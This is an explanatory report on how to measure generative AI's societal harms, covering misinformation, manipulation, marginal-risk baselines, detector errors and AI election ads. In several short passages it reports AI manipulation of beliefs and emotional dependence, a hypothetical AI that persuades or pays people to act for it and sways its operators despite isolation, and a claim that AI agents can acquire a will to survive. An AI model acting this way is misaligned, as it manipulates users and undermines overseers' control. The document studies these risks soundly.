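# Risks to society from generative AI through information, persuasion, work and institutions, and how to assess them

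## What these risks are, and why they need neither a body nor a mind

Generative models are AI systems that produce text, images, audio or video in response to a request. The best known are chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, but people also use generative models to draft emails, answer customers, illustrate advertisements and clone voices. As of December 2026, more than a billion people use AI. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the research with guidance from over 100 experts, estimates that ChatGPT alone had 700 million weekly users in 2025, up from 200 million a year before. In some countries over half the population used AI, while across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America the share probably stayed below a tenth.

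A societal-scale risk is the chance of harm to a population or its institutions, beyond harm to separate individuals. Generative models can spread false information, as when a popular chatbot gives a hundred thousand voters the wrong registration deadline. They can influence opinion, as when a government's chatbot uses one-on-one conversations to persuade people to support a war. They can change work, as when publishers who get passable copy from a model stop hiring the junior writers who would have become their editors. They can also weaken institutions, as when a small-claims court receives so many machine-drafted filings that genuine disputes wait a year. These examples are invented, and none involves a robot or a system that feels or wants anything.

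### Misinformation, persuasion and manipulation

Misinformation is false or misleading content, whatever the intention behind it. Disinformation is misinformation that someone spreads in order to deceive. If a chatbot invents a court ruling, the ruling is misinformation. It becomes disinformation when a litigant who knows it is fake files it anyway. We can use both terms without settling whether a model can intend anything.

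Persuasion means changing what someone believes or does by communicating with them, whether through a doctor's advice or a swindler's pitch. Manipulation is a narrower term for influence that works without the person's full awareness or understanding. Bengio and colleagues contrast it with "rational persuasion", which relies on honest and rational arguments, so that people authentically endorse what they come to believe. They add that researchers disagree about how to tell the two apart.

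Much of the trouble is that "full awareness" leaves open what a person must be aware of. A voter who reads only true statements may know that a chatbot is arguing with her, but not that its owner chose the side, or that the model picked, out of forty facts, the six most likely to move someone her age. In one experiment that Bengio and colleagues tabulate, 1,506 people wrote about social media with the help of AI suggestions that leaned one way. Their beliefs shifted by 13 percentage points, and fewer than 30% noticed the lean. This looks like manipulation if the term means getting round a person's understanding, but perhaps not if it requires a lie or a threat, since the writers could see the suggestions and reject them.

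Intention is also a difficult criterion for separating manipulation from persuasion. Bengio and colleagues define manipulation as influence in pursuit of a goal, yet they also describe manipulative effects that nobody intended. For instance, companion apps that developers tuned to keep users engaged can foster psychological dependence. Experiments measure how far beliefs moved, but that measurement doesn't distinguish manipulation from persuasion. An assessor can report persuasion as a measurement, but has to state a criterion before calling it manipulation.

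### Two meanings of "systemic risk"

Bengio and colleagues sort the risks of general-purpose AI, meaning models that can do many tasks, into three groups. Malicious use means using a model to cause harm deliberately, through fraud, propaganda, cyberattacks or weapons. Malfunctions range from fabricated facts to scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control. Systemic risks come from wide deployment, and can arise even if every user is honest and every system works. The examples given are effects on the labour market and on human autonomy, the ability to make informed choices and act on them.

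False information, persuasion, work and institutions only partly match that division. False information counts as malicious use when a propagandist orders it and as a malfunction when a chatbot makes it up. Persuasion falls mostly under malicious use, and work under systemic risks. The load on courts, journals and public offices has no chapter of its own. Sorting by cause helps to find who could prevent a harm, but it is a poor way to total a society's losses. In July, the United Nations (2026) released the preliminary report of a scientific panel on AI, which instead sorts by the area of life affected, with one heading for economic implications and another for human rights, information and democracy.

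European lawyers use "systemic risk" in a different sense. Under the AI Act, the European Union's law on artificial intelligence, the label imposes legal duties on a model's provider. The European Commission's *Article 3* sets three conditions. The risk must be specific to "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. It must have a significant impact on the EU market, either through the model's reach or through actual or foreseeable harm to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale along the value chain, the line of firms that build on one another's products. The EU AI Act's *Recital 110*, in the law's explanatory preamble, gives examples that include harm to democratic processes and the spread of false content.

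The same case can therefore be systemic in one sense but not the other. Suppose a small group uses the most advanced model available to flood an election with disinformation. Bengio and colleagues would class this as malicious use, but it is a plausible systemic risk under the Act. Now suppose thousands of firms replace junior staff with models a year behind the best. This is clearly a systemic risk for Bengio and colleagues. It probably isn't one under the Act, because the harm does not depend on the most advanced capabilities, and the recital mentions "economic security" but not jobs. Accumulative risk, which is severe harm that builds up from many smaller harms, is different from both.

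### The argument that words suffice

The case that a system without a body can harm a society has three premises.

Institutions act on information. A court rules on filings and testimony, a bank can fail because enough depositors believe it will, and voters choose based on what they think they know. In the Noema interview *AI Will Take Over Human Systems From Within*, the historian Yuval Noah Harari gives a general premise that is hard to dispute: cooperation in very large numbers requires people to agree on laws, norms, values and plans, and information connects them. Even force depends on information. In a talk at Davos in January 2026, transcribed by Digital Watch in *An Honest Conversation on AI and Humanity* (2026), Harari observed that engineers can make weapons and soldiers can wield them, but to build an army somebody has to convince thousands of strangers to cooperate.

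Models now supply much of that information. There is good evidence that they are widely used. According to Bengio and colleagues, hundreds of millions of people meet AI-generated content every day through chat assistants, social media, customer service and companion apps. There is little evidence on how much of the information that a particular court, newspaper or electorate acts on comes from a model, and the share will differ from one to the next. Harari forecast at Davos that most of the words in people's minds will soon originate in a machine, but he gave no figure.

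An AI without a body could get people to carry out physical acts for it. In *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, considers an AI that masters language but not robotics. He writes that it could use dialogue to create a manipulative emotional connection with people, or simply pay them. Organised criminals would probably take well-paid jobs without knowing that the client was an AI. Cutting the system off from the outside world does not prevent this, because its operators still have to talk with it and it can influence them.

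Bengio was writing mainly about future systems that outperform humans on a vast array of tasks, but the premise also holds for much weaker ones. A man with a grudge might act on a chatbot's encouragement, for instance. European law already allows for harm that happens through a person, since the definition of a "serious incident" in Article 3 includes an AI malfunction that leads "directly or indirectly" to a death. Many of the losses at stake, such as a wrong ruling or an election result that half a country refuses to believe, involve no violence or machinery.

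A system that only produces words can therefore do serious harm to a society. The premises don't establish how likely or how large that harm is. They would also hold for pamphlets and radio, so they don't show that AI makes things worse. In *AI has hacked the operating system of human civilization*, an essay The Economist published on 28 April 2023, Harari argues that AI differs from older tools. The printing press and radio spread ideas that humans had thought of, he says, whereas AI can produce new ones and form intimate relationships with millions of people at once. He adds that a human who debates a bot wastes her time trying to change its declared opinions, while the bot uses the exchange to hone its message to her. These claims need evidence of their own.

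In *The Problem With Counterfeit People*, published in The Atlantic on 16 May, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (2023) compared AI systems that pass for human beings online to counterfeit money. The comparison is a good one because forged notes not only cheat the shopkeepers who accept them but, in sufficient numbers, make every note suspect. In the extract posted by Wadler (2023), Dennett argues that democracy depends on the informed consent of the governed, and that counterfeit people distract and confuse citizens and play on their fears until they acquiesce in their own subjugation.

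Dennett, Harari and Bengio made versions of this argument within two months, but these are better treated as one argument than as three independent ones. Schliesser (2023), in *Counterfeit digital persons*, called Dennett's essay alarmist and noted that it amplified concerns Harari had already voiced. In June, Bengio cited Harari on intimacy and used the comparison with counterfeit money himself. All three want to stop machines from passing as people, but the argument's premises do not depend on disguise. People still get information from a chatbot they know is a chatbot, and Bengio and colleagues report that labelling content as AI-generated has not proven effective at reducing manipulation.

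### Why consciousness does not enter into it

None of the premises refers to anything that happens inside the system. If two chatbots produced identical text and only one of them had feelings, the voter, the judge and the employer would respond to both in the same way, so the damage would be the same.

Harari writes that AI shows no sign of consciousness, but that a person's attachment to it is enough to foster fake intimacy. His example is Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who announced in June 2022 that the chatbot LaMDA had become sentient. Lemoine was probably wrong, but he still lost his job over the claim. In the Davos talk that Digital Watch transcribed, Harari went further, saying both that AIs have no "body or a mind" and that AI agents can acquire the will to survive, but the argument about words doesn't depend on either claim.

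What people believe about a system's mind can affect how they respond to it. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) describes a preregistered study by Colombatto, Birch and Fleming in which participants who credited ChatGPT with more knowledge, memory and reasoning were more likely to accept its advice. Crediting it with consciousness showed no such positive link. These findings are correlational, so they don't establish that the belief caused the trust. Attachment seems to work differently. In 582 posts related to mental health from an online forum about Replika, a companion chatbot, Laestadius and colleagues found users who felt obliged to look after the chatbot's supposed needs, sometimes ahead of their own. Because people chose whether to post, we can't tell from this sample how common the experience is. In both cases, any effect comes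 from the user's belief, whether or not it is true. Whether an AI system could be conscious is an open question that matters for how people ought to treat it, which is a separate subject.

### People can check, refuse and correct

The fact that AI must act through people can be seen as a reason to worry less. A bomb harms people whether or not they believe in it, but a reader can look up a claim, ignore it or ask a friend about it. Institutions also have editors, auditors and courts of appeal to catch claims that readers accept.

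Bengio and colleagues give several reasons why manipulation may be harder in the real world than in the laboratory: distributing content often costs more than making it, being wrongly persuaded has worse consequences in real life, and people hear competing views. AI companies that investigated influence operations that used their models found little evidence that people widely shared the content.

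Checking, however, is less dependable than the objection implies. Shaw and Nave, whose work Freire and colleagues review, ran three preregistered experiments with 1,372 participants. Participants took an adapted Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of puzzles with tempting wrong answers, and could consult an AI assistant whose accuracy the researchers varied. Those given faulty advice did worse than people who had no assistant. Consulting the assistant also raised participants' confidence, even when it led them to wrong answers. People may well take more care over their savings or their vote than over puzzles, but many participants accepted the assistant's answers when they could have worked them out themselves.

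People's ability to refuse protects society better against some harms than others. If a false message reaches ten million people and 99.9% of them ignore it, 10,000 still act on it. That many people may bring down a small regional bank if they all try to withdraw their deposits, but switching their votes in a national election usually won't change the result.

Corrections travel through the same channels as falsehoods, so if citizens stop trusting what they hear from strangers, they will also discount the stranger who has the facts right. Dennett thought people's capacity to reason with one another was under attack. As Harari puts it, "Democracy is a conversation, and conversations rely on language." Neither man measured this loss of trust, and how far the damage could go remains a conjecture. Corrections can also come too late. If a fake recording misleads voters in November, an investigation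 may not establish this until March, when the winner is already in office.

Generative AI can harm people without misleading them. An illustrator whose clients switch to an image model loses work, however sceptical the illustrator is. The clients checked the pictures and may have been right to find them good enough. Court clerks can reject every bad filing and still fall behind, because they have to read each one first.

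The objection does show that the amount of AI content is not enough to infer the amount of harm. A million false articles do no harm if nobody reads them. For false information and persuasion, at least, society is harmed only if people see the content, believe it, act on it and fail to put things right in time. A low rate at any one of these steps can keep the harm small.

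## Writing down the path to harm and what to compare it with

"AI will undermine elections" is too vague to measure. "A popular chatbot will give voters the wrong registration deadline, and some of them will lose their vote" describes a path to harm, meaning the chain of events from a model's output to a loss for society. Someone could count what happens at each link. The simplest way to combine the links is to multiply them:

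people reached × change per person reached × duration × severity, minus the baseline

The baseline is what would have happened without the AI system, given the tools people already had. Marginal risk is the risk the system adds to that baseline.

Suppose the chatbot gives the wrong date to 100,000 people, and 2% of them miss the deadline and lose their vote in one election, for a total of 2,000 lost votes. Some of them would have missed the deadline anyway, because people also misread official websites and take bad advice from friends. If that share is 0.5% of the 100,000, the baseline is 500 lost votes and the chatbot has added 1,500.

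### The four factors

The first factor is a number of people, which can be much smaller than the number of outputs or views because one person may account for ten views.

The change per person is an average over everyone reached, including those who ignored the message. An experiment that reports a percentage-point effect has already subtracted a baseline by comparing people who received a treatment with people who did not, so the baseline should not be subtracted again. If the comparison group saw nothing, but in real life would have read a human campaigner's leaflet, the experiment overstates what AI adds. The participants should also resemble the people the system reaches. A chatbot that sways undecided volunteers may have little effect on users who chose it because they agree with it.

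Duration matters because many effects fade, whereas a lost job can reduce someone's income for years. If a conversation moves support for a policy by 4 percentage points and half the remaining effect disappears each week, the total effect over time equals that of a constant 4-point shift lasting ten days. For an election, only the effect remaining on polling day counts, which would be half a point if the conversation took place three weeks earlier.

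Severity is the size of the loss for each person affected, measured in a unit such as votes, wages or months of delay. An estimate in votes can be used to calculate a campaign's cost per persuaded voter, but adding it to an estimate of lost wages requires a common scale of severity.

If the harm might not happen, the product must also include its probability. *CENTRY* (2026), a proposed method for monitoring AI risk, follows the US National Institute of Standards and Technology in combining likelihood with magnitude, and defines risk as the expected magnitude of harm. By that definition, a 1% chance of losing a million votes is the same risk as a certain loss of 10,000. A model's risk also depends on the conditions in which it is used. The chatbot that gave the wrong registration deadline, for example, would do no harm in a country that registers voters automatically.

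### Uploads and listeners on Deezer

*AI music toggle lets users filter content* (Wendel, 2026) reports that the music streaming service Deezer receives nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, more than half of all deliveries on peak days. These tracks account for only 1–3% of streams, and up to 85% of those streams were fraudulent in 2025. If 85% were still fraudulent in October 2026, genuine listening to AI tracks would be 15% of 1–3%, or about 0.15–0.45% of all streams. This estimate is low because 85% is a maximum. If 60% were fraudulent, the range would be 0.4–1.2%.

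Supply is therefore a poor guide to exposure, the number of people who see, hear or talk with AI output and how often. Part of the gap arises because the upload figure covers only new music, while the streaming figure covers the whole catalogue. Deezer's *AI music has surpassed 50% of new music uploads* (2026) attributes the low share of streams to a defence, the company's decision to keep detected AI tracks out of recommendations and editorial playlists. A service without that policy might have a much larger AI audience. The figures also depend on Deezer's detector, which the company sells to others and rates as 99.8% accurate.

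The relevant number depends on the path to harm. Genuine streams show what people listen to, but an assessment of harm to musicians' income should also count fraudulent streams, because fake plays can divert royalties without anybody hearing the song. Deezer removes the fraud it detects from the royalty pool. Fraud involving AI tracks should also be compared with fraud across the whole service, where 8% of all streams were fraudulent in 2025. If AI tracks had no more than 3% of streams that year, they accounted for at most about a third of the fraud.

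### When multiplication fails

Multiplying assumes that each additional person reached adds about the same harm. This is reasonable for many accidents, such as those caused by bad health advice, where Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, expect risk to grow with the number of users. The assumption fails when harm depends on a threshold. Suppose a court can handle 1,000 filings a month. If AI raises the number from 700 to 900, nobody waits longer. If it adds another 200, for a total of 1,100, the backlog grows by 100 cases a month and reaches 1,200 after a year, even though these filings are no worse than the first 200.

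The simple product is also wrong when there is feedback. If each person who believes a rumour convinces half a person more on average, the rumour eventually reaches twice as many believers as it started with. If each convinces 0.9 people, it reaches ten times as many, and at one or more it keeps growing until there is no one left to convince. A small error in measuring how readily people pass something on can therefore change the answer greatly.

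Averaging the effect over everyone reached hides the risk when a few people matter far more than the rest. For example, a forged recording that deceives one central banker may do more damage than one that deceives a million people with no say over interest rates. People could also combine two models with different strengths to do more harm than either allows alone, as Williams and colleagues point out.

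The more general method is to estimate the total harm with and without the AI system and take the difference. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) applies this method to misuse scenarios. It first uses historical frequencies, incident reports and expert review to estimate each step without language models, then estimates how much the models add. The estimates with and without AI can both include the court's capacity or the rumour's rate of spread.

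### The six steps of the marginal-risk framework

The best-known procedure for making this comparison comes from Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. Open models are those whose weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, are widely available to download. The framework adapts threat modelling from computer security. Applied to spear phishing, which means sending scam messages tailored to their victims, the steps are:

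1. Identify the threat. Name the kind of scam, who would carry it out and with what resources, since a lone criminal and a government work differently.
2. Describe the existing risk. Criminals already send such messages without open models.
3. Describe the existing defences, such as spam filters and laws against fraud.
4. Look for evidence of added risk. Filters may catch a scam email whether a person or a model wrote it, so better prose alone doesn't establish that more people will lose money.
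5. Consider how easily people can defend against what is new. Defenders can improve their filters, perhaps with the help of the same models.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions, including how quickly models will improve and how attackers will adapt.

Kapoor and colleagues used the steps to review seven studies, each on a different kind of misuse, and found the analysis incomplete in six. On their own, those six do not establish that open models increased the risk to society, though the researchers stress that an incomplete analysis doesn't make a study wrong.

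Kapoor and colleagues also worked through two cases and reached opposite conclusions. For sexual images made of people without their consent, they judged the added risk considerable, even though people had long used Photoshop to make them and a bot on the messaging app Telegram had produced over 100,000 such images of women with older techniques. Non-experts could now easily make images of a specific person, and the models ran on an ordinary phone or laptop, which made them practically impossible to withdraw. For software that finds security flaws automatically, they judged the added risk low, because attackers already had such tools, defenders could use AI too, and the researchers knew of no malicious user who had succeeded with an open model.

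The evidence behind the second judgment soon became dated. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues reported that an AI agent had found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software in one competition, and that criminal groups were using general-purpose AI in their operations. It remained uncertain whether attackers or defenders would gain more. Because Kapoor and colleagues had listed a stable balance between the two among their assumptions, a reader can see which part of the 2024 analysis to check again.

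The framework's designers acknowledge that it doesn't weigh risks against benefits and can't cover dangers that nobody has thought of. It also concerns deliberate misuse, so it needs some adapting for harms that nobody intends. If employers replace junior staff with AI, the "threat" is an ordinary business decision, and the "defences" include retraining and unemployment insurance. *Sociotechnical Implications of Generative Artificial Intelligence for Information Access* (2024) extends the comparison to search, with existing web search as the baseline for a generative model. A chatbot's wrong answers then count as added harm only to the extent that they mislead people more than web search results did.

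### Which baseline to use

Companies have since adopted marginal risk, but they disagree about what to compare with. The *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, treats heightened marginal risk as one reason for a company's safety framework to cover a danger. Williams and colleagues found that at least six of the thirteen organisations that had published such frameworks by October 2025 referred, explicitly or implicitly, to risk relative to competitors' models. Some of these frameworks let a company relax its safeguards if a rival has released a similarly capable model with weaker safeguards. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an airline successfully arguing that it could relax its safeguards because a competitor had caused more deaths.

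*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* separates a baseline without modern AI from one that includes the riskiest models already available. Suppose voice-cloning fraud cost a country $100 million a year before generative AI, costs $180 million with today's models, and would cost $185 million with one more. The new model would add $5 million to the later baseline, but the total would be $85 million above the earlier one. Sixteen such models would add $80 million, as much as all of today's models together, although each would look almost harmless when compared only with the models already available.

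Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, describe this as a "boiling frog" dynamic, in which total risk rises without anyone noticing. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns of a slippery slope for the same reason, but still recommends looking for substantial increases over standard tools such as internet search. The criticism is a good argument against a moving baseline but a weak one against using any baseline. A pre-AI baseline helps to judge what AI has done to a society, and a post-AI baseline helps to judge what restricting one more model would achieve.

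Percentages can also mislead. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends stating added risk in absolute terms, because a 5% increase in heart attack deaths means far more deaths than a 5% increase in shark attack deaths.

### Common errors, and how little researchers had measured

Assessors who leave out the baseline attribute to AI every scam or false article that involves it, including those that people would have produced anyway. Another common error is treating capability as risk. In a survey of 9,000 people that Deezer commissioned, 97% could not tell AI-generated music from human-made music in a blind test. Models can evidently make convincing songs, but this result doesn't show how many people listen to them or who is worse off as a result. Ziosi and colleagues similarly criticize safety frameworks that use capability thresholds in place of risk, because these thresholds capture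 the possibility of harm but often neglect the circumstances that determine whether it happens.

Incident databases, which collect reports of harm involving AI, can show that a kind of harm occurs and how it came about, but not how common it is. Bengio and colleagues found that AI-assisted scams, fraud and blackmail were well documented, but that systematic data on their prevalence and severity were limited. A rise in reports may reflect more harm, more users or more interest from journalists. ChatGPT's weekly users grew three and a half times in a year, so if reports about it had only tripled, the number per user would have fallen. Some losses are never reported, such as a job that an employer decided not to advertise.

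It is just as easy to read too much into a lack of recorded harm. If an auditor checks 300 randomly chosen conversations and finds nothing harmful, the true rate could still be as high as 1%, because the usual 95% upper limit is about three divided by the number checked. Across ten million conversations, that would be 100,000 harmful ones. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), published in November, leaves out systemic risks on the ground that there is no substantial evidence that open release makes them worse than proprietary release. This limit on scope is defensible, and the framework allows for adding these risks if evidence appears, but the omission is not a finding that open release is safe in this respect.

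For years, researchers wrote about these harms far more than they measured them. *Measuring Changes Caused by Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Lai, Nimmo and colleagues, 2025), written for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, reviewed 86 articles and reports from 2019 to 2024 on generative AI's harms to the information environment. Damage to democratic decision-making was a concern in more than a third of them. Only nine claimed to measure impact, and all nine were one-off studies of limited topics, such as whether people could recognise AI content, how confident they felt about doing so, or whether it affected their memory. These outcomes are not themselves harms such as lost votes or lost jobs. The scarcity of evidence by 2024 doesn't suggest that the harms were small.

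Lai and colleagues attribute much of the difficulty to detection, baselines and other possible causes. Victims and police recorded losses from online scams before generative AI arrived, so later losses can be compared with earlier ones. Research on influence operations consists mostly of separate case studies, which don't provide a baseline. Closed systems such as hospitals and courts are easier to study than a whole democracy because they keep records and fewer outside influences affect the result. Narrowing the question therefore helps. Measuring AI's effect on democracy would take many studies, whereas a survey could establish how many people intended to vote, what information they consulted and whether it sent them to the right place to vote.

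### Deciding before the evidence is in

Testing a model before its release can't fill these gaps, because performance in such tests does not reliably predict usefulness or risk in the real world. Bengio and colleagues call this the "evaluation gap". In one study they cite, researchers trained language models to sound warmer. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, yet scored about as well as more reliable models on standard tests. Tests can also exaggerate a risk. A model that passes a professional exam may still fail at the messier parts of the job, so the exam result would overstate how many workers it could replace.

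Evidence from real use takes time to collect, and the models keep changing in the meantime. Bengio and colleagues call the resulting problem the "evidence dilemma". Governments that act early may adopt useless or harmful measures, while those that wait for conclusive data may leave people unprotected. Which mistake is worse depends partly on which is harder to undo. A government can repeal a badly designed reporting rule, but once thousands of people have downloaded a model's weights, the developer can't recall it.

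Another problem with waiting is that a baseline is hard to reconstruct later. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025) recommends tracking important risks even when nobody can yet measure them. Lai and colleagues suggest that courts require everyone involved in a case to state whether and how they used generative AI. A court that adds this question to its forms now, rather than waiting for proof of harm, can compare cases with and without AI next year without having to guess which filings were written by AI.

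## Estimating how much false content is made, seen and believed

When people post or broadcast false content, it leads to harm in five steps. Someone makes the content, copies of it accumulate, people see it, some of them believe it, and some believers act on it. Suppose a fabricated clip of a candidate reaches a million voters, 40% watch it through, 5% of those who do believe it, and 6% of the believers change their vote. The clip changes 1,200 votes. If each of the three percentages could be off by a factor of two in either direction, the total could be anywhere from 150 to 9,600.

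Most published figures estimate how much false content is made or seen rather than how much is believed, because posts are easier to collect than data on beliefs. Researchers need other methods to measure falsehoods in a chatbot's private answers, since there are no posts to count.

### What AI saves a propagandist

Generative AI saves work in writing and filming. *Generative Propaganda* (Daepp, Cuevas and colleagues, 2025), a study of the use of AI to shape public opinion in Taiwan and India, found that it also helped people move a message between languages and formats, and get it past human and automated detection. Deception was not the main purpose. Indian creators often made their use of AI obvious, because this reduced their legal and reputational risks.

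Comparing an outlet's output before and after it adopts AI is a good way to measure AI's effect. Wack and colleagues did this in 2025 for a Russia-linked news site and found that it published more articles on a wider range of subjects, without becoming less persuasive. The comparison can mislead if the outlet also hires staff or finds new funding at about the same time.

It can be hard to show that a campaign used AI. *Propaganda Forensics* (2026) examines articles from a real influence campaign that rewrote existing press material, and finds direct evidence of AI use in prompts that the operators accidentally left in the text, along with heavily repeated wording. Such evidence is much stronger than a detector's score, but it is available only when operators are careless.

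Cheaper production matters less if most of the money is spent on distribution. If a campaign spends $10,000 making a video and $90,000 placing it, free production would cut the total cost by only a tenth. For someone who posts a video on social media and hopes others will share it, production may be nearly the whole cost.

### Detectors and their errors

Researchers usually rely on software, people's reports or creators' own labels to count AI content in a large collection of posts. *The Synthetic Media Shift* (Chrysidis, Papadopoulos and Papadopoulos, 2026) tested three specialised detectors and three general-purpose models on 10,866 AI-generated images from X and an equal number of real photographs that people had posted with misleading captions. The six tools caught between 41% and 70% of the AI images and wrongly flagged between 15% and 31% of the real photographs as AI-generated.

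Errors of this size can swamp the result when AI images are rare. Take 10,000 images, of which 200 are AI-generated, and a detector that catches 55% of AI images and wrongly flags 15% of real ones, which is close to the performance of GPT-5-mini in the test. It flags 110 AI images and 1,470 real ones, so AI appears to account for 15.8% of the collection when the true share is 2%. If we know both error rates, we can correct the estimate:

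true share = (flagged share − false-alarm rate) ÷ (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

Here that gives (15.8 − 15) ÷ (55 − 15), or 2%. But if the false-alarm rate on this collection were 14%, just one percentage point lower, the same flagged share would imply that 4.4% of the images were AI-generated, more than double the first estimate.

Trends over time are hard to measure for a different reason, which is that detectors can miss more of the newer content. One specialised detector, RINE, caught 75% of the AI images from early 2023 but only 39% of those from late 2025, while its false-alarm rates stayed fairly stable. Leaving false alarms aside, the number of AI images could almost double over those years without RINE catching any more of them.

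Looking for groups of related posts may work better than judging each post alone. *Tracing artificial campaigns in social media streams* (Grimme, 2026) planted AI-written messages in real data and combined a detector's results across users, times and topics, which recovered clear patterns of the planted campaigns. In posts about the 2024 US presidential election, the method showed increasing amounts of AI content and coordinated activity. Coordination does not prove deception, since a candidate's supporters also post about the same topic on the same day.

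Growth rates are also hard to interpret without a starting level. *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations* (2024) cites Hanley and Durumeric's finding that between January 2022 and May 2023 the number of synthetic articles rose by 57.3% on mainstream news sites and by 474% on disinformation sites. A 474% rise means nearly six times as many synthetic articles, but their share could have gone from one in a thousand to about six in a thousand, or from one in ten to more than half.

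### One per cent or sixteen

Bengio and colleagues report that only around 1% of the content flagged as misleading on social media is classified as AI-generated. Two studies of X give much higher shares. Both use Community Notes, a system in which users write notes on posts they consider misleading. X displays a note if raters with different political views find it helpful.

Drolsbach, Demirel and Pröllochs (2025), in *Characterizing AI-Generated Misinformation on Social Media*, examined 82,076 posts from January 2023 to January 2025 with notes that raters had found helpful. They used a language model to identify posts described as AI-generated in their notes, and found 6,024, or 7.3%. Chrysidis and colleagues also included notes on which raters had not reached agreement, but only those about images or videos, and their data ran until January 2026. They classed 16.3% of the image entries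 and 12.8% of the video entries as AI-generated.

Much of the disagreement may come from using different denominators. The percentages from Chrysidis and colleagues correspond to about 21,800 AI-generated items, or 14% of their 152,000 image and video entries. They drew these entries from 1.8 million notes on misleading posts of every kind, and the same items equal 1.2% of those notes. That share is a minimum because the count leaves out AI-written text and posts that X or their authors had removed. An assessor who quotes "1%" or "16%" should say whether the figure refers to all misleading posts or only to pictures.

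These figures cover only posts that somebody chose to write a note about, so they do not measure the AI share of all falsehoods on X. Chrysidis and colleagues cite research in which the most active tenth of contributors wrote about 58% of the notes. Contributors can also recognise AI-generated visuals with obvious errors, such as a politician with six fingers, more easily than AI-written text. Studying only notes that raters found helpful probably raises the AI share of videos, because raters reached agreement on a note for 36% of the AI videos, compared with 30% of real videos with misleading captions.

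Real pictures with false captions remain the most common kind of visual misinformation in this data, at 60% of image entries and 76% of video entries. They are an important part of the baseline, as anyone can relabel an old photograph in seconds. AI seems to have added to older methods of fakery, not just replaced them. Notes on AI-generated images and videos increased steadily while notes on edited ones stayed fairly stable, although contributors may also have become more alert to AI.

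### AI advertising in the 2024 and 2026 elections

Political advertising is easier to measure than ordinary posts because spending on it is recorded. The Wesleyan Media Project, a university group that tracks political advertising, detected less than $50,000 in spending on AI-generated ads in the 2024 US campaigns, according to *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (Rogelberg, 2026).

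Two years later, campaigns spent $187 million promoting such ads in the midterm elections, over 3,000 times as much. The multiple is so large mainly because the 2024 figure was so small. *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (Deck, 2026) takes the $187 million figure from the journalism organisation Poynter and adds that 90% of the ads came from Republican-affiliated groups.

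*How the 2026 Midterms Became a $12 Billion Cycle* (Greenwood, 2026) reports, using data from the tracking firm AdImpact, that political advertisers spent more than $12 billion over the whole election cycle. The AI ads that researchers identified therefore accounted for about 1.6% of total spending. Even if the researchers had found only a tenth of the spending on AI ads, the true share would have been about 16%.

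Wilkins (2026), in *Political Candidates Spending An Obscene Amount of Money on AI-Generated Election Slop*, put the share at nearly a quarter in October. This can't be right. The Wesleyan count at the time was $137 million, which would put total spending at about $550 million, but the Texas Senate race alone attracted $600 million over the cycle.

The share of AI ads that disclosed their use of AI fell as the election approached:

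| Count in 2026 | AI ads found | Spending on them | Share without a disclaimer |
|---|---|---|---|
| May | 33 | about $20 million | 52% |
| Early September | 164 | just under $80 million | 69% |
| To 11 October | 220 | over $137 million | over 70% |

The May disclosure figure is from the Wesleyan Media Project's *Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion*. According to the project's *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026), its researchers found the ads by following news reports, searching for AI disclaimers and having their own staff look for AI visuals. They call the total an undercount because federal law doesn't require disclosure. The method probably also understates the share of ads without a disclaimer, because labelled ads are easier to find than unlabelled ones, which have to look suspicious first.

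The Wesleyan count of AI-made ads includes fabrications, but also ads that used AI only to replace stock footage, such as a handshake, so not every ad it counts is false. Among the fabrications, an ad by Ken Paxton, the Republican candidate for the Senate in Texas, showed his opponent James Talarico writing in a Bible with a crayon and delivering a monologue he never gave. PolitiFact described lifelike ads from the group Citizens for Sanity in which Talarico appears to say that "Jesus Christ was a radical feminist."

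Satire falls between the two. The Texas Tribune (2026) reported on a parody channel's video that showed President Trump as a baby, which YouTube marked as altered or synthetic. Few viewers would mistake it for real footage. Senator John Cornyn posted a more sophisticated video that portrayed his rival Wesley Hunt as a "show dog" and carried no disclosure. Missing disclosure matters more when viewers could mistake the scene for a real event.

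To find out whether AI has made political advertising less truthful, researchers would have to check the claims in a random sample of AI ads and a similar sample of other ads. The spending counts don't include this comparison, and campaigns could mislead voters with selective quotations and ominous music long before 2024.

### From posts to viewers

Researchers cannot convert posts or advertising dollars directly into people reached. For instance, a dollar buys more viewers in some places than in others. Platforms hold the records of who saw what, so outside researchers have to work with public data. Because X restricts its data service, Drolsbach and colleagues could estimate the poster's political leaning for only 27,985 of the posts they studied. Chrysidis and colleagues had to exclude deleted posts and posts from suspended accounts, which may well have included some of the worst posts.

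They could still compare how far different kinds of misleading posts had spread. They called a post viral if it was in the top 1% for its month by total likes, replies and reposts, and then calculated:

virality share = a category's share of viral posts ÷ its share of all posts

A value of 1 means that a category goes viral as often as expected from how common it is. AI-generated images averaged 1.56 and AI-generated videos 1.25, while real pictures and videos with false captions were slightly below 1. Multiplying the averages suggests that AI accounted for roughly a quarter of viral misleading images, compared with a sixth of all misleading images. Drolsbach and colleagues also found that AI-generated misinformation was more likely to go viral, even though it tended to come from smaller accounts.

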